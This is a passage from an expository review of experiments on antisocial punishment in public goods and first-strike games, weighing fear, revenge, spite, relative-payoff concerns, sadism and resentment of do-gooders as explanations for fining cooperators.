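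That second version removes the fear of being struck, but a spiteful player can still pay 100 yen to finish with 1,400 against the other person's 500, at no risk. Almost nobody did, so spite can't explain most of the strikes in the ordinary version. Shame at attacking someone helpless may have held back some people who would enjoy beating an opponent who could strike back, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole drop from 50% to 4%.

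A player who cares only about money may also have good reason to press the button. Let p be the probability that the other person will press, and assume that if both press, each is equally likely to be first. The expected earnings in yen are

waiting: 1,500 − 1,000p

pressing: 1,400 − 450p.

A player does better by pressing when p, the probability that the other will press, is above about 0.18. A player who is sure what the other will do does best to do the same, whether that is waiting or pressing.

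*The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis about the same game, argues that waiting maximises benefits and that players have no reasonable expectation that the other person would want to attack. But people who don't want to attack may still do so out of fear. In a second experiment with the 2013 game, 30% of players pressed. Against an opponent drawn from that group, pressing earned about 1,265 yen on average, compared with about 1,200 for waiting. Players therefore had good reason to fear an attack, even if hardly any of their opponents were hostile.

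Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the experiment with 176 students in Japan but reduced the victim's loss to 500 of the 1,000 yen each player started with. An attack still cost the attacker 100 yen. On the same assumptions, pressing earns a player more on average only if the chance that the other player will attack is above one third. The share who pressed fell to 19%, so this time waiting was the better choice on average. The drop is what one would expect if people strike to protect themselves, though it comes from comparing separate experiments.

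After the game, Mifune and colleagues asked people how worried they had been that the other person would press faster. On a seven-point scale, those who pressed averaged 5.5 and those who did not averaged 3.7. A spiteful player in a hurry to win would also have worried about a faster opponent, so this question alone doesn't distinguish the motives very well. A question about which outcome would be more satisfying helps more. Of the 34 people who attacked, 17 said they would be more satisfied if both players held back than if their own attack succeeded, 12 said they would be equally satisfied, and only five preferred the successful attack. They answered after learning how the game had ended, and some may have wanted to look less aggressive than they were.

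When the threat lasts for many rounds, even more people may strike. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) introduced a game in which two players build up earnings over time, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on, and can't strike back. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and found that mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. According to Abbink and colleagues, fear led as many as 80% of players to strike, although they gained no money by it. This figure isn't comparable with the 50% in the one-shot game, because players had many chances to strike. Someone with a 10% chance of striking in each round has a 65% chance of striking at least once in ten rounds.

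Abbink and colleagues then changed when a player could strike safely. Players could buy weapons, called "tokens" in the experiment, and a player with more weapons could deactivate the other. If both had the same number, a strike deactivated both. Strikes became far more common in a version that gave one player a permanent head start, so that the two could never have equal numbers. Fear may not explain all of these strikes, since striking early also saved a player the cost of buying more weapons. But the result fits the idea behind second-strike capability in nuclear strategy, that a country has little reason to attack first if its opponent can still retaliate.

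### When striking first does not protect

A player in the standard public goods game can't prevent a fine by imposing one. Most of the attacks in the first-strike games may have been attempts at self-protection, so the high attack rates in those games are weak evidence of how often free riders will fine cooperators in the standard game.

An experiment at the University of California, Irvine is a closer match. In *A Study of the Triggers of Conflict and Emotional Reactions*, Caldara, McBride and colleagues (2017) had people earn $10 by solving arithmetic problems, then paired them with strangers for one decision. A player could pay $1 to destroy up to $10 of the other person's money, which gave the attacker no protection. Three of 43 players (7%) attacked when only they could, compared with 10 of 56 (18%) when both players could.

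Anger at an expected attack would produce this increase of 11 percentage points, which is much smaller than the jump from 4% to 50% in the game where attacking protected the attacker. The experiments differed in country, stakes and rules, so the comparison is only rough. The increase in Irvine is also uncertain. Caldara and colleagues report p = 0.056, but that is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.11. Attackers destroyed roughly $6 in both versions.

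Attacks also increased by about this much when people had nothing to fear from the other person. In a third version, only one player could attack, but there was a one-in-three chance that the computer would destroy some of the other person's money anyway, and the victim never learned the cause. Here 20% attacked. They may have felt less responsible for the damage, or liked that the victim might blame the computer. Likewise, when both players can attack, people who are neither afraid nor angry may find an attack easier to justify because the other person could do the same to them.

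## Spite and the wish to be ahead

In the Irvine experiment, a few players paid to destroy the money of a stranger who could do nothing to them. Neither fear nor revenge explains this. Some people may value another person's loss for its own sake, and others may value it because it puts them further ahead. These two motives lead to different predictions about when people will find it worth paying to fine someone.

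### What a spiteful player gains from a fine

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, call a sanction spiteful if the punisher puts a negative value on the target's earnings, however the target behaved and whoever was richer beforehand. The simplest formula for such a person is

U = own earnings − s × (sum of the others' earnings).

The weight s measures how spiteful the player is. Someone with s = 0 is selfish, and someone with s = 0.5 would give up as much as 50 cents to make another person lose a dollar. At a punishment ratio of 1:3, each point spent on punishment changes U by −1 + 3s, so punishing raises U when s exceeds 1/3. At a ratio of 1:k, the threshold is 1/k.

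The target's contribution doesn't appear in this calculation, so a spiteful player should punish free riders as readily as cooperators. The same player should also free ride by giving nothing, because in the 2008 game giving a token costs the giver 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 between them, which lowers U by 0.6 + 1.2s.

Punishment in some cities did look rather indiscriminate. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, reanalysed the 2008 data and compared how often players fined people who had given less than themselves and how often they fined everyone else. The difference was not significant in Muscat, Minsk, Riyadh, Samara and Dnipropetrovsk. Sylwester and colleagues calculate that over half of the participants in Muscat, Samara, Riyadh and Athens fined both kinds of people. Spite would produce this pattern, but so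 would a mixture of players with different grievances.

The formula is certainly too simple in one respect. A player with s = 0.5 gains half a unit of U from every token spent, so they should assign all ten points to each of the other three players whenever they can afford it, but hardly anyone does. Spite, if it exists, must weaken after the first few points.

### Being ahead of one person or of everyone

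Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, give a game-theory example of someone who would rather get $4 while the other player gets $1 than have both get $5. This person gives up $1 to gain a $3 lead. Similarly, a punisher who pays 1 unit to take 3 from a single rival shifts the gap between them by 2 units in the punisher's favour.

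With four players it is harder to get ahead. Suppose the punisher compares their own earnings with the average of the other three. A point costs the punisher one token and takes three from one of the others, which lowers the average of the three by exactly one. The punisher's position relative to the average has not changed at all. Thöni makes the same point by adding up the separate comparisons: the punisher gains two tokens on the target and loses one against each of the two bystanders. In a group of n players, the change is

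−1 + k / (n − 1),

so punishing improves a player's position only if k, the loss per token spent, is larger than the number of other players. In the 2008 experiment both numbers were three.

The wish to be ahead turns out to be a limited form of the spite in the first formula. Let r be the value a player puts on each token of lead over a single rival:

U = own earnings + r × (own earnings − rival's earnings).

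Collecting the terms shows that this player trades off the two incomes exactly like a spiteful player with s = r / (1 + r), which is below 1 however large r is. For a player who compares their income with the average of three others, the equivalent weight on each of the others is a third of that. This is always below the 1/3 needed to make a 1:3 fine worthwhile, so such a player will not punish anyone in the 2008 game.

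Thöni calls this a serious flaw in the idea that punishers want higher relative earnings. It is serious only if people care equally about how they compare with each other player, and they may well pick one person to beat. But a player who wants to come first has little reason to pick a cooperator. If two players give 20 tokens and two give nothing, the contributors earn 16 each and the free riders 36 each. A free rider who wants to come first should fine the other free rider, since both contributors are already far behind. The wish to be ahead can explain fines on cooperators only if punishers want a bigger lead over someone they are already beating.

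### Why a dislike of inequality predicts something else

A free rider who dislikes inequality should have no reason to punish contributors. In the earlier example, the free rider has 44 tokens and the three contributors have 24 each. If the free rider spends one token punishing a contributor, the gap between them grows from 20 to 22. The gaps with the other two contributors each shrink from 20 to 19, so the total gap stays the same and the free rider has one token less.

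Thöni showed that there are exceptions. He used a standard model by Fehr and Schmidt, in which a player with earnings xᵢ has the utility

uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The sums run over the other players. The parameter α measures how much it hurts to have less than someone else, and β how much it hurts to have more. The model assumes that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that β is below 1, so that nobody destroys their own money just to stop being ahead.

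In his first example there are three players, and each token in the project pays half a token to each of them. Two players give 20 and the third gives nothing, so they earn 20, 20 and 40. One of the contributors, the "enforcer", has α = 4 and β = 0.6, and starts with a utility of 20 − 2 × 20 = −20. If the enforcer spends ten tokens to take 30 from the free rider, the enforcer and the free rider both end up with 10. But the other contributor, who paid for no punishment, still has 20, and being behind that player leaves the enforcer's utility at −10. The enforcer does better by spending 20 tokens in all, to take 40 from the free rider and 20 from the fellow contributor. Everyone then has nothing, and the enforcer's utility rises to zero. (The real experiments capped fines at 30 tokens per punisher and target, so nobody could have done exactly this.)

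The victim can also be someone who gave more than the enforcer. In a four-player example, the enforcer gives 9 tokens and the others give 0, 11 and 20, which leaves the enforcer with 27 and the others with 36, 25 and 16. An enforcer with α = 1 fines only the free rider, and stops when their own earnings fall to 25. An enforcer with α = 4 keeps fining until the free rider, the player who gave 11 and the enforcer all have 20. The player who gave 11 loses five tokens for leaving someone else to pay for punishing the free rider.

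Two conditions follow, whatever players believe about each other. Someone with the highest earnings in the group before punishment never punishes. And a player who fines an equal or higher contributor must also be fining someone who gave less, because the only reason for the fine is to avoid falling behind while punishing a richer player. (Strictly, the second condition assumes that enforcers share the punishing equally.)

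Most antisocial punishment breaks these rules. Thöni checked a 2002 experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which 120 people played six rounds and never met anyone twice. The top earners in each group caused 78% of the losses from antisocial punishment. On average, they took 1.60 tokens from each person who had earned no more than they had, while everyone else took 0.43. In 75% of the cases with antisocial punishment, the punisher did not fine any lower contributors. The share was 72% in the one-shot games in Russia and Switzerland and 75.5% across the 16 cities of the 2008 study.

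So inequality aversion could explain roughly a quarter of the cases. The true share is probably lower, because a vengeful or spiteful player who fines several people at once also meets the second condition. The share that inequality aversion could explain was highest in Riyadh, at 42%. Riyadh and Bonn were the only cities where top earners did not punish antisocially more than others did.

Thöni suggests that top earners may punish more because they can enjoy destroying other people's income without falling behind. But top earners are usually the free riders, so revenge and fear could also produce this pattern. And when everyone gives 20 tokens, all four players count as top earners, so some of these fines were between players who had earned the same amount.

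### What people do when fines cost more

If people fine cooperators to get ahead, they should stop once a fine no longer helps them do so. The table gives the predictions at three prices. The last two columns show how many tokens a punisher gains or loses relative to others for each token spent.

| Punisher's cost : target's loss | Spite weight needed | Against one rival | Against the average of three |
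|---|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | above 1/3 | +2 | 0 |
| 1:1 | above 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 3:1 | above 3 | −0.67 | −0.89 |

The wish to be ahead of one rival never produces a spite weight of 1 or more, so it can't explain any punishment at 1:1 or 3:1. A player who stops punishing at 1:1 may have that wish, but may instead moderately dislike other people's earnings in general, or have some quite different motive that doesn't justify the higher price. It is therefore much easier to use price to rule out relative-payoff spite as the explanation for a fine than to confirm it.

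Falk and colleagues ran the experiment that fits relative-payoff spite best. Students in Zurich played a single prisoner's dilemma in groups of three and, as in Cheung's experiment, chose their fines in advance. In one version, each token spent on a fine cut a cooperator's payoff by 3⅓ or a defector's by 2½. Both numbers exceed two, the number of other players, so even someone who compared their payoff with the average could improve their relative position by punishing. In that version, 16 of the 47 defectors (34%) fined cooperators. In the other version, each token cut the target's payoff by only one, and none of the 46 defectors fined a cooperator, though one fined another defector.

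Unlike the defectors, most cooperators were willing to pay more to punish. At the lower price, 68% of them fined defectors, and at 1:1, 60% still did. Those who punished at 1:1 took almost as much from defectors as those who punished at the lower price, so they spent about two and a half times as much money.

This also makes pre-emptive retaliation a less likely motive for the defectors. Cooperators punished nearly as harshly at 1:1, so defectors could expect almost as much punishment in both versions. If defectors had been retaliating in advance, a few would presumably have continued at the higher price. They could not have been avenging an earlier fine, because they played only once.

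Taking money from cooperators was cheaper than taking it from defectors, so a player who disliked everyone's earnings equally should have fined cooperators first. But 40% of defectors fined other defectors, slightly more than the 34% who fined cooperators, though the difference was not significant. Fining defectors would make sense for a player who wanted to come first, because only another defector could match their earnings. The 34% may also be somewhat high, since 4 of 23 defectors (17%) fined cooperators in a control version where people reacted to actual choices.

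In other experiments, antisocial punishment continued even when punishing cost more. Egas and Riedl (2008), whose results Sylwester and colleagues summarise, had Dutch speakers around the world play repeated public goods games at several prices. When the punisher paid one token to take three from the target, antisocial punishment made up 28% of all punishment. In two versions where punisher and target lost the same amount, its share was 22.3% and 18.5%. When the punisher paid three tokens to take one, the share was still 13%. Total punishment also becomes rarer as the price rises, so the number of fines on cooperators probably fell by more than half. Still, someone who wanted to be ahead would never pay three tokens to take one. Spite could explain that choice only if its weight were above 3, which would mean giving up $3 to cost a stranger $1. Some other motive, or a mistake, seems more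 likely.

In *The demand for punishment*, Carpenter (2006) varied the price of punishment within each session. Seventy-two students at Middlebury College played 15 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. The cost of removing one token from someone went from 0.25 to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 tokens, or through the same prices in reverse. Each player could see and fine only one other member of the group, so everyone had one obvious rival. People bought less punishment when the price rose, but only modestly less. According to Sylwester and colleagues, free riders who fined cooperators did not respond to the price at all, while free riders who fined other free riders responded the most.

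Relative-payoff spite predicts the opposite for the first group, with fines at prices of 0.25 and 0.5 and none at 1 or above. In a sample of 72, the minority who were insensitive to price may be only a few people, so the absence of a price effect is an imprecise result. It is still some evidence against the view that free riders fine cooperators to get ahead.

Participants in Falk and colleagues' experiment made one decision, while those in the other two experiments played many rounds and could carry a grudge from one round to the next. Anger from earlier rounds may explain why expensive fines on cooperators appeared only in the repeated games. The cheap fines could have come largely from the wish to be ahead. The experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

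Some evidence suggests that antisocial punishers want to take money, not merely express disapproval. Masclet and colleagues (2003), as summarized by Sylwester and colleagues, let players send reprimands that affected nobody's earnings. People still reprimanded free riders, but antisocial punishment vanished. Free riders are also less willing than cooperators to pay for information about what others have given, which makes sense if they don't much care whom they fine.

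*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) is the most systematic recent attempt to separate these motives. In the study, 2,010 people in Britain and the United States played six one-shot games in which another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing. Participants could then pay 10 pence to fine that player. The fine was 30 pence in five of the games and 10 pence in the sixth.

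Someone who always wants to improve their relative position should punish thieves and non-thieves alike in every game except the 1:1 game. Someone who only wants to turn a tie into a lead should punish only where the theft has left the two players with equal amounts and the fine would break the tie. Someone who wants revenge should punish thieves in the 1:1 game as well. The most common strategy was never to punish. Among people who did punish, the choices fitted a wish for equality better than a wish to change anyone's behaviour. However, Claessens and colleagues studied theft, and a player who doesn't steal hasn't necessarily helped the group, so their results bear more on why people punish in general than on why they punish cooperators.

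### Destroying money for no reason

Economists can test for spite more cleanly with money-burning experiments, which have no shared project, so nobody has behaved well or badly. Thöni cites several, including one by Zizzo and Oswald (2001), as evidence that some people will reduce a stranger's income even when it costs them money. He suggests that a simple desire to destroy may account for some antisocial punishment.

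How much people destroy depends heavily on the set-up. Sylwester and colleagues report that participants in the Netherlands destroyed a partner's money in 40% of decisions when they had no retaliation to fear (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009). In Ukraine, the rate was about 11% when the partner could tell what had happened and 25% when the partner could not be sure of the cause (Abbink and Herrmann, 2011). Attacks in the Irvine experiment were also more common when the victim might blame the computer. This pattern suggests that shame normally restrains a good deal of spite. Players in the 2008 study were anonymous, but their victims knew that a person had fined them.

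These rates may overstate how much people enjoy doing harm, because participants who can only punish may do so just to have something to do. Sylwester and colleagues raise this possibility and cite a 2009 experiment by Rand and others, in which punishment almost disappeared when players could pay to reward each other as well as to punish. Strongly spiteful people should have kept punishing even when they could also reward.

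Saijo and Nakamura (1995) found apparent spite in an experiment without fines. They raised the return from the shared project until each token given paid 1.43 tokens to every member, including the giver, so a selfish participant would give everything and gain 0.43 per token. Many participants still held tokens back. Keeping a token cost them 0.43 and cost each of the others 1.43, so it put them one token further ahead of everybody at once, which a 1:3 fine in a group of four can't do. Saijo and Nakamura concluded that some people care more about their rank than about their earnings. Kümmerli and others (2010) found the same behaviour with a similar design but attributed it to imperfect play and a reluctance to choose extremes, although many of their participants regarded the others as competitors.

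Estimates of how many people are spiteful range from about one in eight to one in four. Sylwester and colleagues report that when psychologists ask people to choose between ways of dividing money with a stranger, about 12% consistently pick the division that gives them the largest lead over the stranger. Marcus and colleagues cite estimates of 20%, from a mathematical model that Levine fitted to several games, and roughly 25%, from a bidding experiment by Kimbrough and Reiss. The 25% estimate is the least relevant here because the bidders could raise a rival's price at no cost to themselves.

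Marcus and colleagues say an act is spiteful only if it leaves the spiteful person worse off. They also count turning down a stingy offer as spite, even though the offer provoked the refusal. Such a refusal would be spite under the wider definition used in AI safety, which includes vengefulness, but not under the strict one.

### Everyday sadism

Sadism differs from the wish to be ahead because a sadist enjoys the harm itself and need not care who earns more. An experiment with 99 students at the University of Ulm tested whether people with mild sadistic tendencies are the ones who punish cooperators. The students answered six questions about enjoying cruelty. About half then wrote about their own death, and the rest about a visit to the dentist. The idea was that a reminder of death threatens self-esteem, which some people restore by dominating others. Everyone then played six rounds of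 the usual four-player game at 1:3, in groups that changed each round.

Thirty-four students punished antisocially at least once. Those with higher sadism scores punished antisocially more after writing about death than after writing about the dentist, while the topic made no significant difference for those with lower scores. This pattern held when the analysis controlled for the fines each student had received, which makes revenge a less likely explanation. Sadism scores didn't predict punishment of free riders after either topic, which is some evidence that the two kinds of punishment have different causes.

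The result is modest, however. It rests on an interaction between two variables in a small sample. The average sadism score was 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so even a "high" scorer, at about 2.9, mostly denied enjoying cruelty. The stakes were also small. One token was worth one euro cent, and the 34 antisocial punishers spent about nine tokens each over the whole game, although the rules allowed up to 30 per round. They may not have been willing to punish if it had cost them several euros.

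### Spite that pays off later

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is aggression in a competition for status. On their account, a person who hurts cooperators loses money now but gains rank and a reputation for toughness, which bring rewards later. This might explain why the tendency exists, but punishers don't have to be planning for those rewards. A player can feel plain spite in a one-shot game because spite was useful in the settings where people acquired it.

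The account assumes that rank brings large and lasting benefits, that people compete mainly with members of their own group, and that others can see who is being aggressive. The first two assumptions imply that cooperators will suffer most in poorer and more hierarchical societies. In the 2008 data, antisocial punishment was indeed more common in countries with lower income per head and in those that score high on "power distance", a measure of how unequal a society is. But these correlations have the same weaknesses as the one with the rule of law.

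The assumption about visibility is the weak point. Punishment in the 2008 experiment was anonymous, so nobody could gain status by it. Sylwester and colleagues reply that anonymity may lead some people to fall back on aggression as a more basic way to establish dominance. But it is hard to see how anyone can dominate people who don't know who is punishing them, unless the behaviour is a habit carried over from outside the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, as they acknowledge, people who punish free riders tend to gain a good reputation, so punishing cooperators may be much rarer there than in the experiments.

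Rand and Nowak offer an evolutionary explanation that doesn't depend on reputation. Earlier models found that punishment helps cooperation evolve, but most let only cooperators punish and only defectors be punished. Rand and Nowak's model lets anyone punish anyone. Players are drawn at random into groups, where they can cooperate, defect, or stay out of the project as "loners" for a fixed payment. Loners earn more than they would in a project where everyone defects, but less than in one where everyone cooperates. Afterwards, each player can pay to fine others based on what those others did. A strategy combines one of the three actions with one of eight rules about whom to fine, which makes 24 strategies. Strategies that earn more spread through the population, and new ones occasionally appear at random.

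Without punishment, the population cycles between cooperators, defectors and loners. Defectors exploit cooperators and replace them, loners do better than a population of defectors, and cooperators who find each other do better than loners. On average, 34% of the population cooperates. When only cooperators can punish, and they can punish only defectors, cooperation rises to 87%. When all 24 strategies are allowed, cooperation falls back to 34%, and about 40% of the population follows a strategy that punishes cooperators. Roughly four fifths of those punishers are loners.

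A numerical example shows why it helps loners to punish people who have done them no harm. Suppose loners receive 1, contributions of 1 are tripled and shared among those taking part, and each fine costs the punisher 0.3 and the target 1. Two cooperators in a group with three loners earn 2 each, against the loners' 1, so cooperation spreads. If all three loners fine both cooperators, each cooperator drops to −1 and each loner to 0.4. The loners are poorer than before, but they are now ahead of the cooperators, and in this model the strategies with higher payoffs spread. Once the cooperators have gone, the loners have nobody to fine, so the habit costs them nothing. Evolution thus favours something that looks like relative-payoff spite, even though the model contains no feelings.

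The conclusion depends on the option to stay out. When Rand and Nowak made the game compulsory, as it is in nearly all the experiments, defectors who punish cooperators were always the most common strategy and evolution never favoured cooperation. People cooperate far more than that, so Rand and Nowak infer that our preferences evolved in settings where people could opt out. The model also leaves out reputation. In other simulations, described by Sylwester and colleagues, players could learn about each other's past behaviour, and only the punishment of free riders survived.

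Rand and Nowak tested two predictions of the model with online participants. In one experiment, people who took a fixed 50 cents instead of joining an optional game gave less in a second, compulsory game. In the other, with 196 people, those who had opted out spent more on fining full contributors in a compulsory game with punishment (p = 0.003). Both results fit the model, but Rand and Nowak say that evolved intuitions are not the only possible explanation. Someone who expects strangers to be selfish would also take the 50 cents and give little afterwards, and might be suspicious of anyone who gave everything.

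## Resentment of people who make others look bad

A purely spiteful player would fine anybody, and a player who wants to come first would mostly fine other free riders. Someone who resents do-gooders would fine the most generous person in the group for being generous. Psychologists have good evidence that people derogate do-gooders when it costs nothing, but the evidence that people will pay to do it is weaker.

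### Why someone else's virtue can sting

Suppose a neighbour spends her evenings volunteering at a hospital. Monin (2007), in *Holier than me?*, describes three ways this might bother someone who stays at home.

The simplest is moral inferiority. The person agrees that volunteering is good and sees that the neighbour does more of it, as a slow runner sees that someone else is faster. In moral confusion, the person had never thought about volunteering and now wonders whether it was wrong not to. In anticipated reproach, the person expects the neighbour to look down on them. Monin suggests this may be the most important of the three. It also applies most widely, because the two people need not agree about what is right. Someone who sees nothing immoral in driving a large SUV may still resent hybrid owners for seeming sanctimonious.

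People can defend themselves by changing their opinion of the neighbour. They may suspect her motives and decide she volunteers because her church pushes her to, or because she is lonely. If her kindness is too obvious to deny, they can trivialise it by treating her as naive or weak. Monin reserves the term "do-gooder derogation" for this response, though later researchers use it more broadly. He cites a 1986 study by Liebrand and others, in which people who defected in social dilemmas tended to see cooperators as moral but weak. If the neighbour is plainly good and strong, people can still reject her by deciding they just don't like her.

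The same neighbour might also inspire people. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls this "elevation", a warm feeling people get from seeing unexpected kindness, which makes them want to do good themselves. Monin argues that a morally better person is more threatening when they resemble us, because we can dismiss a saint or a martyr as too different to compare ourselves with. The threat also depends on whether we have just faced the same choice and done worse.

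Monin and two colleagues tested this last condition by showing participants someone who refused to do a task because it had racist undertones. Participants who only watched liked and respected this rebel more than someone who complied. Others were first given the task themselves, and nearly all of them did it. This group liked the rebel less than the person who complied. The difference between the two groups was greatest among people who said being moral was important to their self-image.

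A public goods game seems more likely to produce resentment than admiration, because everyone has the same tokens and the same options, and a free rider has just done the opposite of what the contributors did. But free riders who don't care about being good should feel little inferiority, so Monin's account predicts the most resentment among people who gave little and still think of themselves as decent.

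### Meat eaters and vegetarians

*Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2012) tested the role of anticipated reproach by asking meat eaters about vegetarians. Most people have eaten meat since childhood without feeling bad about it, so any resentment of vegetarians is more likely to come from feeling judged than from feeling guilty.

In the first study, 47 students who ate meat wrote down three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and five judges rated how positive or negative the words were. Of the students, 47% wrote at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". On a morality scale from −3 to 3, the students rated vegetarians 0.32 points higher than other people, but expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.89 points higher. The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative the student's words were. The correlation was −0.52 for feeling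 superior to non-vegetarians in general and −0.41 for feeling superior to the student personally.

These correlations may be inflated. Calling vegetarians preachy is nearly the same as saying that they look down on others, so the study partly measured one belief twice.

The second study was an experiment with 255 students. Half of them thought about how vegetarians would judge their morality before rating vegetarians on a list of traits, and the other half gave their ratings first. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are worse, those who thought about the judgement first rated vegetarians 3.79 on average, and the others rated them 3.62 (p < 0.02). The difference is about a third of a standard deviation. Both averages are on the favourable side of the midpoint, so the students became slightly less positive about vegetarians rather than hostile.

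The nine traits in the average included how judgemental and how conceited vegetarians are. If students had rated vegetarians about three quarters of a point worse on each of these two traits, that would account for the whole difference, even if their opinion of vegetarians' kindness or intelligence had not changed.

People also seem to overestimate how harshly do-gooders judge them. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, meat eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14 on average, but vegetarians rated it at −0.33. Free riders in an anonymous game never hear what contributors think of them, so they cannot correct a similar mistake.

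### Expelling the generous

Parks and Stone (2010), in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, found resentment in a setting closer to the public goods game. They had set out to study how people treat group members who abuse a shared resource and did not expect this result.

Live Science's *Moochers and Do-Gooders Both Shunned, Study Finds* describes the first of four studies. Each of 104 students believed they were playing with four other people, but a computer controlled all four. Each player got ten points and could invest them in a bank, which then doubled. Each could then withdraw up to a quarter of the bank, and whatever remained doubled again. The points became tickets in a lottery for meal coupons. Three of the computer's players made moderate choices, while the fourth was usually more extreme, such as by investing a lot and withdrawing little.

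The students wanted to expel a member who invested little and took a lot, and they were indifferent to one who invested and took equal amounts. But a member who invested a lot and took little was as unpopular as the selfish one. Parks and Stone found the same result in two further studies, which also ruled out that students saw the generous member as confused or unpredictable.

In the fourth study, students were asked for their reasons. Nearly two thirds of the answers were about looking bad by comparison, such as "People would ask why we can't be like him." About a third were complaints that the person was too different from everyone else. A few students suspected a trick and thought the person would start taking more later, the kind of suspicion Monin describes.

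Students who complained about looking bad objected to the standard the generous member set, which is do-gooder derogation. Those who complained that the member was different from the others seem to have thought the member was breaking a rule, which Parks describes on his Washington State University page as giving in proportion to what one gets. Someone who wants to enforce that rule may dislike anyone who breaks it, including selfish people, even without feeling shown up.

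People may resent a generous group member because he makes them look bad or because nobody else is doing the same. Researchers could separate these reasons by adding a second generous member. One student said that the generosity would have been fine if somebody else had been doing the same, but a student who worried about looking bad should find two generous members worse than one. The students' comments alone don't always separate the reasons. Raihani and Power (2021), in *No good deed goes unpunished*, quote a participant who gave both: "No one else is doing what he does. He makes us all look bad."

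The students could also lose points by expelling a generous member. If the member had been investing all ten points, the bank would hold 20 fewer points after doubling, and a student who withdrew a quarter of it would get five fewer. But the students didn't have to spend any points to say whom they wanted out, and they may not have thought about the points they would lose.

### From dislike to a fine

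All three of Monin's defences are changes of opinion or attitude, which people can make without paying anything. Meat eaters, for example, can call vegetarians preachy for free. A player has to pay to fine a cooperator, and it isn't obvious what a resentful player gets for the money, since the fine doesn't change what the contributor gave or how little the free rider gave by comparison.

In a repeated game, a fine might discourage the contributor and so lower the standard in later rounds, but this is a very expensive way to look better. Going by Fu and Putterman's estimate for the 2008 experiment, a free rider would have to spend nearly seven tokens on fines to narrow the gap between the contributor's contribution and their own by one token. Contributing one more token would narrow it by the same amount at a net cost of 0.6 tokens. In a one-shot game, a fine can't lower anyone's contribution.

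Resentful players may still enjoy hurting the person who shows them up, just as vengeful players enjoy hurting someone who fined them. If so, they should be angrier at more generous people and welcome cheap ways to express it. But free riders in Weber and colleagues' study were no angrier at more generous people, and those in Cheung's study did not single out more generous people for fines. Antisocial punishment also disappeared when Masclet and colleagues let players send free reprimands. This is especially hard to reconcile with do-gooder derogation, since a reprimand is much closer to a rude word about vegetarians than a fine is. Some players may have held back because reprimanding someone for giving too much seems absurd, but the same embarrassment should also have put people off fining generous players.

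### Competing for a partner

Looking bad matters more when someone is about to choose a partner. Pat Barclay writes in *Why we sometimes hate the good guy* (The Conversation) that generosity is relative, so one person's good reputation makes others look worse. People who want to be chosen can respond by giving more or by getting their rivals to give less.

In *Why hate the good guy?*, Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested whether people use fines for the second purpose. The Association for Psychological Science describes the game in *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!”*. Groups of four played five rounds in which every dollar put into the shared project was doubled and the total was divided equally. After each round, players could anonymously pay $1 to take $3 from someone else. Half of the groups also had an observer, who picked one player each round as a partner for a separate two-person game. That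 player could earn extra money, so everyone had a reason to want the observer's approval.

Players punished antisocially more when they were competing to be chosen by the observer. Contributions rose from round to round in groups without an observer, where players mainly fined people who gave little, but not in the competitive groups. Pleasant and Barclay report that differences in contributions, punishment of low contributors or confusion about the rules cannot explain the extra antisocial punishment. They also took account of players who had been fined for giving little and then fined someone else in the next round, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

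This is the best evidence that people will pay to stop others from making them look bad. The fines cost real money, and the experimenters created the competition. But a player could act this way without resenting anybody. If being chosen by the observer is worth $5, spending $1 on a fine is a good investment when it raises the punisher's chance of being chosen by more than 20 percentage points. This would not be spite either, because the punisher expects to gain later. Competition may also have made people keener to beat their rivals in general, including in earnings.

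The last round could help show whether players fine cooperators out of calculation or resentment. If the observer judges players by contributions they have already made, a fine in the last round comes too late to improve anyone's chances with the observer. Calculating players should then stop fining cooperators, while resentful ones might continue. Pleasant and Barclay have published their data, so other researchers may be able to check this.

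### The most generous of twelve

If people resent do-gooders, they should mainly fine whoever stands out most. This pattern is hard to detect in groups of four, where there is little difference between a high contributor and the highest, so Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) used groups of twelve in *Justine Effect*. They named the effect after the virtuous, much-abused heroine of a novel by the Marquis de Sade.

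The 118 participants, mostly science students in Prague, played six rounds with fines and six without. They could see everyone's contributions but could not track anyone from one round to the next. Overall, people who gave more received fewer penalty points (rank correlation −0.67). Among the top quarter of contributions in each group, however, the correlation was positive (0.25). The contributors who ranked around ninth out of twelve, counting up from the lowest, received the fewest penalty points.

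The highest contributors received 0.31 penalty points per round on average, and those between the median and the top received 0.16. Highest contributors who gave far more than everyone else received 0.47. These penalties are small compared with the roughly 1.6 points the average player handed out per round, and even the most generous players were punished much less than free riders. The analysis treats repeated decisions by the same people as independent, so the evidence that punishment rises again for the highest contributors is weaker than its p-value of less than 0.001 suggests.

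Kuběna and colleagues classed 25 of the 118 participants as malicious. In at least one round, these people had fined higher contributors more heavily than lower ones and also fined someone who gave more than the median. Fifteen of them fined the top contributor at least once. As a group, the 25 gave the least, both with and without fines.

Players who fined the most generous contributors also chose an inefficient target. Each of the first two penalty points assigned to a player cost the punisher one Czech koruna and cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. When the average contribution is 12 koruna, someone who gave nothing has 44 koruna and someone who gave all 20 has 24, so a point takes 4.4 koruna from the free rider and only 2.4 from the full contributor. A player who wanted to destroy as much money as possible, or to overtake a rival, should have fined the free rider. Spite and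 the wish to be ahead are therefore poor explanations for these fines.

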